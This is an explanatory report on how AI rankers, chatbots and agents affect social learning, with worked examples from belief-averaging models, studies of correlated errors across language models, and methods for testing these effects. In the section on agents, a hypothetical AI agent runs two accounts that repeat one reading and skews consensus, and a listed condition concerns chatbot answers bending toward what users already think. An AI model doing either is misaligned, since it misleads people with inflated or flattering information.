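# Whether societies can still learn the truth when AI systems carry their information: the conditions and how to test them

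## How populations learn from each other, and the part AI systems now play

Social learning means forming beliefs from what other people say and do as well as from one's own evidence. A patient does this by asking friends about a surgeon, and a farmer does it by watching which seed the neighbours plant. Sociologists, statisticians and economists have modelled the process since the 1950s. Much of their work concerns whether a population whose members together hold enough evidence to work out a fact will end up believing it. That depends a great deal on who listens to whom, and on whether people notice when they are hearing the same information twice.

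AI systems now play a part in how people learn from each other. Feed rankers choose which posts people see, chatbots answer their questions, and AI agents write posts and replies. Here, an AI intermediary means any AI system that selects, summarises or writes what people learn from. The older models still apply, but some of their parts change, so it helps to understand those models first.

### State, signal and network

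Suppose all the houses on a street draw water from one well, and the neighbours want to know whether the water is safe. The fact they are trying to learn is the *state*. Here it is the nitrate level in the well, which is safe below 50 milligrams per litre. Nobody observes the state directly, but each household dips a cheap test strip. The reading is that household's *signal*, a piece of first-hand evidence that may be wrong. The neighbours then talk to each other, and the *network* describes who listens to whom, and how much.

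Combining many unreliable test strips can give a reliable result if their errors are independent. Suppose each strip shows only "safe" or "unsafe" and is right 70% of the time. The majority result is right 78% of the time with three strips, 92% with eleven, and more than 99.9% with 101. This is why theorists compare the belief a population reaches with the belief it would hold if somebody pooled all its signals. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, call the distance between these two beliefs the *learning gap*. *Asymptotic learning* occurs when beliefs come arbitrarily close to the truth as the population grows or time passes.

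Learning also depends on what neighbours can observe about each other. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares people who can see all earlier signals with people who can see only earlier choices. On the street, this means either reading the neighbours' strips or only watching whether they drink the water. When people can read all the earlier strips, their beliefs approach the truth by the law of large numbers. If they can see only who drinks, a few early choices can start an information cascade, in which people copy their predecessors and ignore their own signals.

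### Reasoning about sources, or averaging them

Suppose one household tests the well, gets a bad reading and tells two others, who have no test strips. Both pass the warning to a fourth household, which has then heard two warnings based on the same test.

A *Bayesian* learner works out where each belief came from, sees that both warnings trace back to one strip, and counts that strip's result once. Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, study a connected network whose members keep telling their neighbours how probable they think each answer is. If all of them are Bayesian and their signals are independent given the state, every member ends up with the belief they would have held after seeing every signal in the network. The chance that this belief favours the wrong answer falls exponentially as the number of people grows.

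That result depends on the independence assumption. In a counterexample from the same survey, two people each hold a random digit, 0 or 1, and the state is whether the digits differ. Either digit alone gives no information about the state, so both people report "50%" forever, although the two digits together determine it.

A more practical worry is that Bayesian reasoning requires knowledge of the network that people rarely have. *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks* (2019) assumes that everyone gets rich signals and can act on them in fine gradations, so the network is the only obstacle. Learning can still become arbitrarily slow when the network prevents people from telling how much their sources relied on the same earlier source. Calculations on college students' Facebook friendship networks also showed substantial losses of information.

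A *DeGroot* learner, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, skips the detective work. In each round the learner takes a weighted average of the beliefs they hear and adopts it as their own:

$$p_i(t) = \sum_j T_{ij}\, p_j(t-1)$$

Here $p_i(t)$ is person $i$'s belief in round $t$, and $T_{ij}$ is the weight that $i$ gives to person $j$. Each person's weights add up to 1. In the street example, the fourth household hears two warnings and counts them as two.

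Golub and Jackson (2007) explain in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that a Bayesian would do much the same as the DeGroot rule in the first round. If the signals are independent and their errors follow a bell curve, a Bayesian would average them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The rule goes wrong from the second round, when the neighbours' beliefs already contain each other's signals, and perhaps the learner's own, but the learner still averages them as if they were all new information.

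### Three people, worked by hand

Golub and Jackson give a three-person network small enough to work through on paper. In a version set on the street, Ada listens to Ben and Cleo equally, Ben listens only to Ada, and Cleo listens only to Ben. The true nitrate level is 44, so the water is safe. Ada's strip reads 70, Ben's 50 and Cleo's 15. The strips are poor, but their average reading of 45 is very nearly right.

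| Round | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (own strip) | 70 | 50 | 15 |
| 1 | 32.5 | 70 | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | 32.5 | 70 |
| 3 | 51.25 | 60 | 32.5 |
| 4 | 46.25 | 51.25 | 60 |
| 10 | 51.56 | 49.84 | 52.19 |
| Limit | 51 | 51 | 51 |

All three eventually agree on 51 and stop drinking safe water. Their learning gap is 6, the distance between 51 and the pooled value of 45.

The 51 comes from each person's *influence*, the weight of their starting belief in the final one. A person's influence is the sum of their listeners' influences, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives them. Ben gives all his weight to Ada, so her influence equals his. Ada gives half of hers to Cleo, so Cleo's influence is half of Ada's. The three influences add up to 1, so Ada's is 2/5, Ben's is 2/5 and Cleo's is 1/5. The final belief is then 2/5 × 70 + 2/5 × 50 + 1/5 × 15 = 51.

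If Ada and Cleo swap strips, the evidence on the street and the pooled estimate of 45 stay the same, but the three now agree on 40 and keep drinking. Whether they get the right answer depends on who happened to have the worst strip.

Agreement is easy to reach under the DeGroot rule. Beliefs converge to a single value whenever a chain of listening leads from each person to every other and the network does not trap beliefs in a repeating cycle. (Such a cycle would appear if Cleo listened to Ada instead of Ben, because Ada would then swap beliefs with the other two for ever.) Golub and Jackson find that the speed of consensus has no bearing on its accuracy. They also prove that a population of DeGroot learners with independent signals converges to the truth as it grows exactly when the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero.

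People in real networks also tend to be connected mostly to people like themselves, which is called *homophily*. Suppose two streets of equal size share a well, and their average readings are 20 points apart. If people give 60% of their weight to their own street and 40% to the other, the difference shrinks to a fifth of its size each round and falls below one point in two rounds. With weights of 90% and 10%, it takes fourteen rounds. Both streets still reach the pooled average in this symmetrical case, but more slowly. When one group is larger than the other, homophily can also distort the consensus because, as Acemoglu and colleagues note, members of the majority reinforce each other and their signals can get more than their due weight.

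### What people do in experiments

Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, looked for both kinds of learner among 665 Indian villagers and 350 students at a university in Mexico City. They placed seven people at a time in a network and gave each a noisy signal about a yes-or-no fact. The subjects then guessed repeatedly, each time seeing their neighbours' previous guesses. The best-fitting share of Bayesians was 10% among the villagers and 50% among the students. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points, but the raw behaviour also suggests that Bayesians were more common among the students.

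The clearest sign of averaging comes from clans, which are sets of people who each have more links inside the set than outside it. If the members of a clan all follow the majority of their neighbours and ever agree on a wrong answer, they will never leave it. In cases where Bayesians would have changed their answer, villagers whose clan had agreed on a wrong one kept it 94.6% of the time, compared with 30.3% for students.

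Another of their measures, how often people fail to copy a better-informed neighbour, deserves less weight. It assumes that a Bayesian would copy, but *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, by Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, shows that copying is optimal only under a stricter condition than the original paper stated. Agranov and colleagues also ran laboratory experiments, and neither the Bayesian nor the DeGroot model fit the data, even after allowing for noise. Networks with central influencers performed poorly even when the signals were accurate, which is consistent with averaging.

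The DeGroot rule is a rough model of how people learn. It is useful for finding where a network is likely to go wrong, but much less useful for predicting how large the error will be.

Subjects in the village experiment could pass on only a yes or a no, and such coarse messages let small groups get stuck. DeGroot learners who can pass on exact beliefs do learn the truth in large networks where nobody has more than a fixed number of links. An AI system makes messages coarser in the same way when it summarizes "three strips, averaging 45, widely scattered" as "residents think the water is safe".

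### Three kinds of AI intermediary

In the models, a network consists of members and the weights they give each other. AI intermediaries can be sorted by which of these they change. The baseline for comparing the effects is a street where Ada, Ben and Cleo read everyone's posts, including their own, with equal attention. They reach the pooled estimate of 45 in one round.

*Rankers*, the systems that order a social feed, a list of videos or a page of search results, change who hears whom. Suppose the neighbourhood app puts Ada's alarming reading at the top, so that everyone gives her half their attention and splits the rest between Ben and Cleo. The neighbours now settle on 51.25 and declare the water unsafe, even though nobody has posted anything false and the app has written nothing.

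*Chatbots* add a source that many people share. Suppose all three neighbours ask the same chatbot, it answers 58 every time, and they give that answer 30% of the weight in each round. They believe 48.9 after one round, 51.6 after two, and eventually 58, whatever their own strips showed. Mossel and Tamuz set a version of this as an exercise, in which a "cheater" who never changes position takes the chatbot's place. The arithmetic overstates the danger for people who remember having asked before, since only a thoroughly naive learner treats the tenth identical answer as new evidence. It also assumes that the chatbot never learns. Acemoglu and colleagues instead model an AI aggregator that forms its output from the population's beliefs and feeds it back to them.

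*Agents* add members. An AI agent with an account can post, reply and vote, and other people may count it as one more neighbour. Whether extra members help depends on whether they bring new evidence or repeat what others have said. If an agent runs two accounts that repeat Ada's 70, the street has five members and settles on 55. If the two accounts instead post readings from separate sensors in the well, say 46 and 41, the street settles on 44.4, closer to the truth than it could have got alone.

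Existing theory covers only part of this. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) puts search engines, recommenders and language models into one framework. Ranking is part of a factor that amplifies errors as they pass between people, and a second number gives the share of each person's information that comes from AI. This is a sensible way to study whether errors grow or die out overall, but it is too coarse to show which part of a given network is at fault, and it does not include AI agents as members of the network.

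A single product can also play more than one of these roles. A search engine that shows an AI summary above its links is both a ranker and a shared source. When someone asks a chatbot whether a newspaper is reliable, the chatbot helps set how much weight that person gives the newspaper.

### How many people get news this way

Rankers have by far the largest reach. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. It found that 54% of respondents get news from social media and video networks, compared with 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' own websites and apps. This is the first year in which the platforms lead. Most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok say they generally see news only while they are there for something else, so the feed largely determines what they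 see.

Chatbots are well behind the main sources of news, but their use is growing. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. The figure is 17% among people aged 18 to 24 and 5% in the oldest group. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Use doubled within a year in South Korea and Greece but did not increase in the United States, Britain, France or Germany.

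These numbers are probably not small enough to ignore. They cover only standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so they leave out the AI summaries in search engines. They also cover only news, and people may ask a chatbot about well water without thinking of their question as news. In the Institute's earlier survey of six markets, weekly use of generative AI for any purpose rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

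Some 38% of those who get news from chatbots belong to the Institute's most avid group of news consumers, compared with 22% of all respondents. If friends and relatives rely on these people for news, chatbots' answers will spread well beyond the people who asked, though the survey did not measure this. In the same survey, 42% of chatbot news users say they always or often click through to the original source. The true figure may be lower, since people tend to overstate how often they check sources.

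### The conditions to test

No single theorem covers a network that contains all these systems. What the models and experiments do supply is a set of conditions whose failure can lead a population away from the truth, even when its members hold good evidence:

- People's sources make their mistakes independently of one another.
- No person, outlet or AI system dominates what everyone ends up believing.
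- People keep gathering first-hand evidence, and they use it.
- What reaches people does not depend on what they already believe or on what holds their attention.
- The answers that AI systems give are accurate.
- Those answers do not bend towards what the user already thinks.
- AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and writing do not feed their own earlier errors back into them.

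## Choosing the question, the measure of truth and the comparison

Testing any of these conditions requires a specific question, a standard for the right answer and something to compare the network with. An assessor should settle all three in advance, because the same chatbot can look helpful or harmful depending on the choices.

### A question with a checkable answer

"Does this feed keep residents well informed?" is too vague to test. It is much better to ask what nitrate level residents think their well has, because a laboratory can measure the actual level.

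Medicine offers many questions of this kind. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), a randomised trial of AI features on search pages, used medical questions with clear answers in Cochrane reviews (systematic reviews of the evidence on a treatment). Forecasts also work if the assessor can wait for the event. They suit *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which is about the mistakes AI forecasters share and whether people adopt them.

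Experimenters can also design a question whose answer they know. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) put 600 people in groups of four and had them estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds. Everyone saw a thermometer that was always right, though the experimenters warned that it might be noisy.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose the best of three job candidates. For each candidate, each member saw four facts that everyone had and two that nobody else had. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by combining what its members knew.

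A test of how well a chatbot weighs evidence needs questions whose answers the chatbot can neither recall nor look up. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) used Cochrane reviews published after the training data of all three chatbots ended. The chatbots could still search the web, so the prompt included an instruction meant to keep them away from the reviews. Users do want a chatbot to look up the answer to a settled question, but a network that does well on settled questions may still do badly on new ones, which have no answer to look up.

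Some questions have no checkable answer yet, such as whether a new chemical in well water will harm people in thirty years. For these, an assessor can test the same network on similar questions that do have answers, or measure how much of the evidence gets through. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, the members of each group held between them six private facts about the best candidate. Groups working without AI mentioned an average of only 1.7 of the six, which is a bad sign even if nobody knows who the best candidate is.

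Questions of value, such as whether the town should pay for a new well, have no state of the world to learn, but they usually involve factual questions that do, such as what the well would cost.

### The pooled benchmark and the learning gap

The fair standard for a network is the pooled estimate, because no network can get more out of people's evidence than the evidence contains. When signals are unbiased and equally precise, this is their simple average:

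$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is person $i$'s signal. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the learning gap from this benchmark twice, once for the consensus without AI, $p^{*}$, and once for the consensus with it, $p^{**}$:

$$\Delta_0 = |p^{*} - \hat\theta| \qquad \Delta_1 = |p^{**} - \hat\theta|$$

The AI system improves learning if $\Delta_1$ is smaller than $\Delta_0$. If some signals are more precise than others, the benchmark should weight each by the inverse of its error variance. A laboratory kit with a typical error of 5 milligrams then counts as much as sixteen test strips with a typical error of 20 milligrams each.

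The benchmark separates errors caused by the network from errors caused by the evidence. Ada, Ben and Cleo settled on 51 when the true value was 44, an error of 7. The way they listened to each other caused 6 of that error, and the strips caused the other 1.

The definition of the gap does not include the true state $\theta$, so an assessor can measure the gap even when nobody knows the truth, by collecting people's own estimates before they talk to each other or consult an AI system. But a small gap does not prove that the population is right. If every strip comes from the same faulty batch, the pooled estimate is wrong too.

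The pool should also include any evidence that the AI system brings. The aggregator in Acemoglu and colleagues' model brings no evidence of its own, so people's signals are enough there. But the AI agent that posted two new sensor readings moved the street's estimate from 45 to 44.4, closer to the truth. Against the old benchmark, which pools only people's signals, that improvement would count as a learning gap of 0.6.

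### Compared with what?

Córdova and colleagues gave some groups an AI facilitator that summarised the chat, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement, but did not know the facts about the candidates. With it, 56.5% of groups got the right answer, compared with 32.6% of groups without it. The researchers chose this comparison because most groups have no facilitator. Groups that pooled all their information would always find the best candidate, and the AI facilitator closed only about a third of the gap between groups without it and that ideal. How it would compare with a skilled human facilitator is an open question.

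A group counted as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and the facilitator made unanimous votes much more common. Some of the improvement may therefore come from members going along with the majority. In the groups whose members got private messages from the facilitator, accuracy rose just as much as in the others, but there was no clear increase in the private facts they shared about the best candidate.

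Whether AI or people prove more accurate can also reverse when the comparison moves from individuals to crowds. In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025), a study of recognising emotions, OpenAI's older model GPT-4o was more accurate than a single person, but on one of the tests crowds of people reached 96.0% and crowds of GPT-4o answers 92.4%. In *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025), individual language models scored 0.61 on average and individual people 0.55, but combining people's answers raised their score to 0.611, about the same as a single model's.

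For most decisions, the right comparison is whatever people would use without the AI system. For a medical question, that is probably an ordinary search page. *Can You Tell Me?* tested a search page with an AI overview and another with the same overview plus a chatbot. Comparing these two shows what the chatbot adds for people who already get AI overviews, but not whether they would be better off with plain links. Expert reviews are a much harder standard. They are useful for finding out how much a chatbot misses, but few of its users would otherwise have asked a team of reviewers.

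A comparison without AI is hard to arrange, because taking a system away from people does not return them to where they were before they used it. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, compare this to asking long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. They would still speak the language, so a careless experimenter would conclude that the app had taught them nothing.

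### Why individual accuracy is not enough

Many studies test whether people's answers get closer to the truth after they consult an AI system. Individual answers can improve in this way while the group's combined answer gets worse.

Suppose the truth is 60 and four people estimate 40, 50, 60 and 70. Their average is 55. The *average individual error* is the mean of their squared distances from the truth, (400 + 100 + 0 + 100)/4 = 150. The *collective error* is the squared distance of their average from the truth, 5² = 25. Their *diversity* is the mean squared distance of their estimates from their own average, (225 + 25 + 25 + 225)/4 = 125. These numbers always obey the same identity:

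$$\underbrace{(\bar x-\theta)^2}_{\text{collective error}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2}_{\text{average individual error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}_{\text{diversity}}$$

The identity follows from splitting each person's error into two parts, $x_i-\theta = (x_i-\bar x) + (\bar x-\theta)$. Squaring this gives the square of each part plus a cross term, $2(x_i-\bar x)(\bar x-\theta)$. The differences $x_i-\bar x$ sum to zero over the group, so the cross terms average to zero. Average individual error therefore equals diversity plus collective error, and subtracting diversity from both sides gives the identity.

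Now suppose a chatbot answers 52, and everyone moves halfway towards that answer. The table compares this with two alternatives. In one, the chatbot answers 68, which is just as far from the truth. In the other, there is no chatbot, and the four listen to each other equally until they agree.

| | Estimates | Average individual error | Diversity | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40, 50, 60, 70 | 150 | 125 | 25 |
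| Chatbot answers 52 | 46, 51, 56, 61 | 73.5 | 31.25 | 42.25 |
| Chatbot answers 68 | 54, 59, 64, 69 | 33.5 | 31.25 | 2.25 |
| No chatbot, people talk | 55, 55, 55, 55 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The chatbot that answers 52 is more accurate than the typical person but less accurate than the average of the four people's answers. It brings three of the four closer to the truth and halves the average individual error, but it also pulls the group's average further below 60. The chatbot that answers 68 helps the group because its answer is too high, while the group's average is too low.

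In *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, Pilgrim and Becker (2024) apply the identity before and after people influence each other. The change in individual error equals the change in collective error plus the change in diversity. With the chatbot that answers 52, collective error rises by 17.25 and diversity falls by 93.75, so individual error falls by 76.5. They also reanalysed 2,236 trials, from six earlier papers, in which people shared estimates or talked. Diversity fell in 90% of the trials. Where everyone had equal access to the others, people who revised their estimates usually became more accurate, even if their group became less accurate.

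This pattern is good for people who act on their own, such as a household deciding whether to drink the water tonight. It is less good for a vote, or for any later stage at which people learn from each other. If the four now talk until they agree, each ends up at 53.5, with an error of 42.25, compared with 25 if they had talked without ever asking the chatbot. A study that ended right after the chatbot's answer would have recorded only the improvement.

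*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that the identity does not prove that more diversity makes a group more accurate, since a change that raises diversity can also raise individual error. If the person at 70 had said 110 instead, diversity would have risen from 125 to 725, and collective error would still have been 25. The identity guarantees only that collective error never exceeds average individual error. An assessor should report collective error, average individual error and diversity.

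### Attitudes are not accuracy

Experiments on social platforms often don't measure whether people believe what is true. The well-known experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X mainly measured political attitudes, such as how much people dislike the other party. These results matter for other reasons, but an attitude has no correct value, so we cannot tell from a change in it whether anyone learned anything.

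Agreement is an especially poor substitute for accuracy. In some of Salahshour and colleagues' groups, the software slightly altered a person's estimate before posting it, so several people could see the same wrong number. In others, it altered the number separately for each reader. Groups with the shared errors spent more rounds tightly clustered around a wrong temperature, and would have appeared successful on a measure of polarisation.

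A single experiment can also find a benefit on one outcome and a harm on another. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a 2024 trial by Arceneaux, Foucault and others, which found that Facebook increases political knowledge and reduces well-being. The knowledge result is the relevant one for assessing social learning.

### Randomising people or networks

Most trials give an AI system to randomly chosen individuals and compare them with everyone else. Because the two groups talk to each other, this comparison can miss the system's effect. Suppose only the people who started at 40 and 70 ask the chatbot that answers 52. They move to 46 and 61, and then all four people talk until they agree on 54.25. The chatbot has changed what everyone believes, but users and non-users now agree, so the trial shows no effect.

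Trencséni (2026), in *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, calculates how much of an effect such a trial can miss, using a model in which people post more when their friends do. Suppose a new feature makes each user write one extra post, and each round of friends responds with half as many extra posts as the last. If everyone has the feature, the total effect is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2 extra posts each. In a trial, friends' responses reach users with and without the feature alike, so the difference between the two groups stays at 1, half of the true effect. If each round instead produces 90% as many extra posts as the last, the trial measures only a tenth of the true effect. Running the trial for longer does not reduce the error. These figures assume that people have similar numbers of friends, and they concern posting rather than beliefs. But facts and errors also pass from friend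 to friend, so trials that measure beliefs have the same problem.

The remedy is to randomise clusters of people who mostly interact with each other, rather than individuals. In *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, Min, Yang and colleagues (2026) used both methods at once to test changes meant to make people share more videos on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Sharing rose by 7.8% when they randomised individuals and by 26.6% when they randomised clusters. Even the larger figure may be too low, because more than half of all shares on the platform still crossed from one cluster to another.

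| Design | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise individuals | What happens to one person who uses the system while everyone else carries on as before | Effects that pass between people |
| Randomise individuals and also measure their friends | Some of what users pass on | Effects further along the chain |
| Randomise groups or clusters | What happens when nearly everyone around a person uses the system too | Effects that leak between groups |
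| Take the system away from current users | What happens when people stop | Effects that stopping does not undo |

Measuring effects on participants' friends can be very informative. In a Facebook experiment that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe, letting people announce that they had voted produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through their friends. Individual trials remain useful for personal decisions, because someone deciding whether to stop using a chatbot would be stopping while others still use it.

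Randomising groups makes estimates less precise, because precision depends on the number of groups rather than the number of people. Córdova and colleagues recruited 414 people but had only 46 groups in each condition. Their best estimate is that the AI facilitator multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.7, but the data are compatible with anything from 1.15 to 6.3.

Outsiders can rarely randomise a platform's users in clusters, but they can randomise places, as researchers in Mexico did with municipalities in a study of political information in Facebook ads. If a company releases a feature in some places before others, outsiders can also compare the early places with the late ones. Researchers used Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges in this way to estimate its effect on students' mental health. Such a comparison includes what people pass on to each other within each place,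 but it depends on the assumption that the early and late places would otherwise have changed in the same way.

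## Testing whether people's sources err independently

With 101 test strips that are each right 70% of the time, the majority reading is almost never wrong, as long as the strips err independently. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, proved a general version of this in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers. Every member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and their errors are independent. Then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. (The theorem compares odd group sizes, to avoid ties.)

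The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that such votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each voter is right 60% of the time, about 60% of the votes in a very large group will be correct, so the majority will be right.

### When everyone uses the same source

People can make the same mistake without talking to each other, as when their test strips come from the same faulty batch. Shared evidence, concepts and methods can all have this effect, so a secret ballot does not make errors independent.

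Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, give the example of wind blowing an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. The hair would be as convincing to a large jury as to a small one. They prove that, as a jury whose members share the same evidence grows, its chance of reaching the right verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 100%. If every household on the street uses test strips from one batch, and one batch in twenty gives mostly wrong readings, the majority will be right at most about 95% of the time, however many households test.

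A chatbot can be a shared source of this kind. Suppose 101 people are each right 60% of the time and err independently, so their majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all adopt the answer of one chatbot that is right 90% of the time, each person is much more accurate, but the majority is now right only 90% of the time. The group therefore makes about five times as many mistakes.

A shared source is more accurate than the majority of these 101 people if it is right more than about 98% of the time. The threshold is lower for smaller groups. A source that is right 90% of the time is more accurate than the majority of 39 such people, but not of 41. The case for a shared source is strongest where people know little. If each person is right less than half the time, adding people makes the majority less accurate, and almost any decent source is an improvement.

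The number of people who copy the source also matters, because when the source is wrong, the majority of a very large crowd can still be right if enough people ignore it. Suppose a share $c$ of the crowd copies the wrong source and the rest are right 60% of the time. The share of correct votes is then $0.6(1-c)$, which is above one half only if fewer than one person in six copies.

### Error correlation and effective crowd size

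The error correlation, $r$, measures how strongly two people's mistakes go together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Suppose $n$ people each make an unbiased estimate with error variance $s^2$, and every pair has the same error correlation. The variance of their average is:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[n s^2 + n(n-1)\,r s^2\right] = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

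The term $n s^2$ comes from the individual errors, and the other term comes from the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of people, each of which adds $r s^2$. As the crowd grows, $(1-r)/n$ approaches zero but $r$ stays the same, so averaging over more people does not remove the error they share.

An average of $m$ independent estimates has variance $s^2/m$. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for $m$ gives the *effective crowd size*, the number of independent people who would do as well:

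$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With 10,000 people and a correlation of just 0.05, the effective size is about 20.

| Error correlation | 10 people | 100 people | 10,000 people | Upper limit ($1/r$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If each person's test strip has a typical error of 20 milligrams, the average of 10,000 strips with independent errors has a typical error of 0.2 milligrams. If the errors of any two strips have a correlation of 0.05, the average has a typical error of 4.5 milligrams, barely better than one laboratory kit with a typical error of 5.

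A little shared advice is enough to produce a correlation of that size. Suppose people's own estimates have independent errors of typically 20 milligrams, and they all give 30% of the weight to the same chatbot, whose typical error is 10 milligrams. Each person's error variance is then $(0.7 \times 20)^2 + (0.3 \times 10)^2 = 196 + 9 = 205$. Only the 9 comes from the shared chatbot, so the correlation between any two people's errors is $9/205$, or about 0.044.

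The typical individual error falls from 20 to 14.3 milligrams. But the typical error of the average of 10,000 people rises from 0.2 to 3 milligrams, because everyone has taken on the same share of the chatbot's mistake. The chatbot makes the average more accurate in groups of up to 22 people and less accurate in larger groups.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlated errors reduce what a crowd knows even if everyone understands that the errors are correlated. People who don't realize the errors are correlated also become too confident. Suppose someone who thinks a well is equally likely to be safe or unsafe reads five posts saying that it is unsafe, all repeating the result of one test strip that is right 70% of the time. The posts should make them 70% sure that the water is unsafe, but if they think each post reports a separate strip, they will raise the odds of 7 to 3 to the fifth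 power and end up 98.6% sure.

Dasaratha and He (2017), in *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, study a whole population that makes this mistake. People act in turn, and each sees a private signal and the beliefs of some predecessors. They wrongly assume that every predecessor relied only on a private signal. Unlike people in an information cascade, they use their own signal and see exactly what others believe, but they can still end up with false beliefs.

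If everyone sees all their predecessors' beliefs, the second person combines their own signal with the first person's. The third adds both predecessors' beliefs to their own signal, and so counts the first signal twice. The fourth counts it four times, and the count doubles with each new person. By the tenth person, the first signal has half the total weight (256 of 512). If the signals are equally precise and follow a bell curve, the tenth person's belief is about as accurate as a proper average of three signals, and the hundredth person's is no more accurate.

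Dasaratha and He prove that such learners, like DeGroot learners, reliably reach the truth only if nobody's signal has more than a negligible influence on the group's opinion. In their model, adding links or breaking down the separation between two groups makes a wrong consensus more likely. This is surprising because such changes usually help rational learners or at least speed up agreement. With naive learners, faster agreement means people repeat early opinions more often before new evidence arrives.

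They tested the prediction by placing people in sequences of 40 and asking each to guess which of two states was true. Each person had a 25% chance of seeing any given predecessor's guess in the sparse networks and a 75% chance in the dense ones. The last eight people in the sparse networks were right 12.6% more often than people who saw no one else's guesses, while the last eight in the dense networks were right 5.7% more often. The gain from social learning was about twice as large in the sparse networks. Density made no significant difference to accuracy averaged over all 40 people, because early guessers did better in the dense networks. The harm from double counting appeared later in the sequence, so a short test could easily miss it.

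Letting people see each other's estimates can also make their errors more alike. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues gave 144 people simple estimation tasks and found that even mild social influence reduced the diversity of their estimates without reducing the collective error. The estimates also shifted so that the truth lay closer to the edge of their range, which makes the range a worse guide for an outsider. People became more confident as their estimates converged, without becoming more accurate.

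Talking isn't harmful in every group. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends on how centralised the network is and how people's first estimates are distributed. An assessor therefore has to measure the effect of talking in the network being assessed.

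Salahshour and colleagues also found that shared errors did more harm than separate ones in their room-temperature experiment because peer influence then pushed people in the same direction. People were no more inclined to follow their peers when the errors were shared. The researchers calculated that shared errors in a group of four add three times as much variance to the group's social information as separate ones. An AI summary that thousands of people read is likely to have the same problem, since any mistake in it reaches all of them.

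### Do different AI systems make different mistakes?

Using different chatbots may not make people's errors independent, because language models often give the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On the one with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

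*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even more agreement. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not pick it out. (Nor could a user easily pick out the best model without an answer key.)

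These agreement rates are not values of $r$, which also depends on how often models go wrong on the same questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated $r$ directly for nine models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average error correlation was 0.39, which gives the nine models an effective size of 2.2.

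All nine models were wrong on 51 of the items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% Kohli calculates for independent judges. Using models from different companies helped little. The two most similar models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

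Panels of people had effective sizes of 4.0 to 5.8. That comparison probably favors people, since the answer key was a human majority. The models are no longer the newest, and the correlation may be different for current ones. Still, Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy gives little reason to expect that better models will make more varied mistakes. At a correlation of 0.39, asking three chatbots gives the equivalent of 1.7 independent opinions, so someone who counts them as three will be too confident.

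### Less varied ideas

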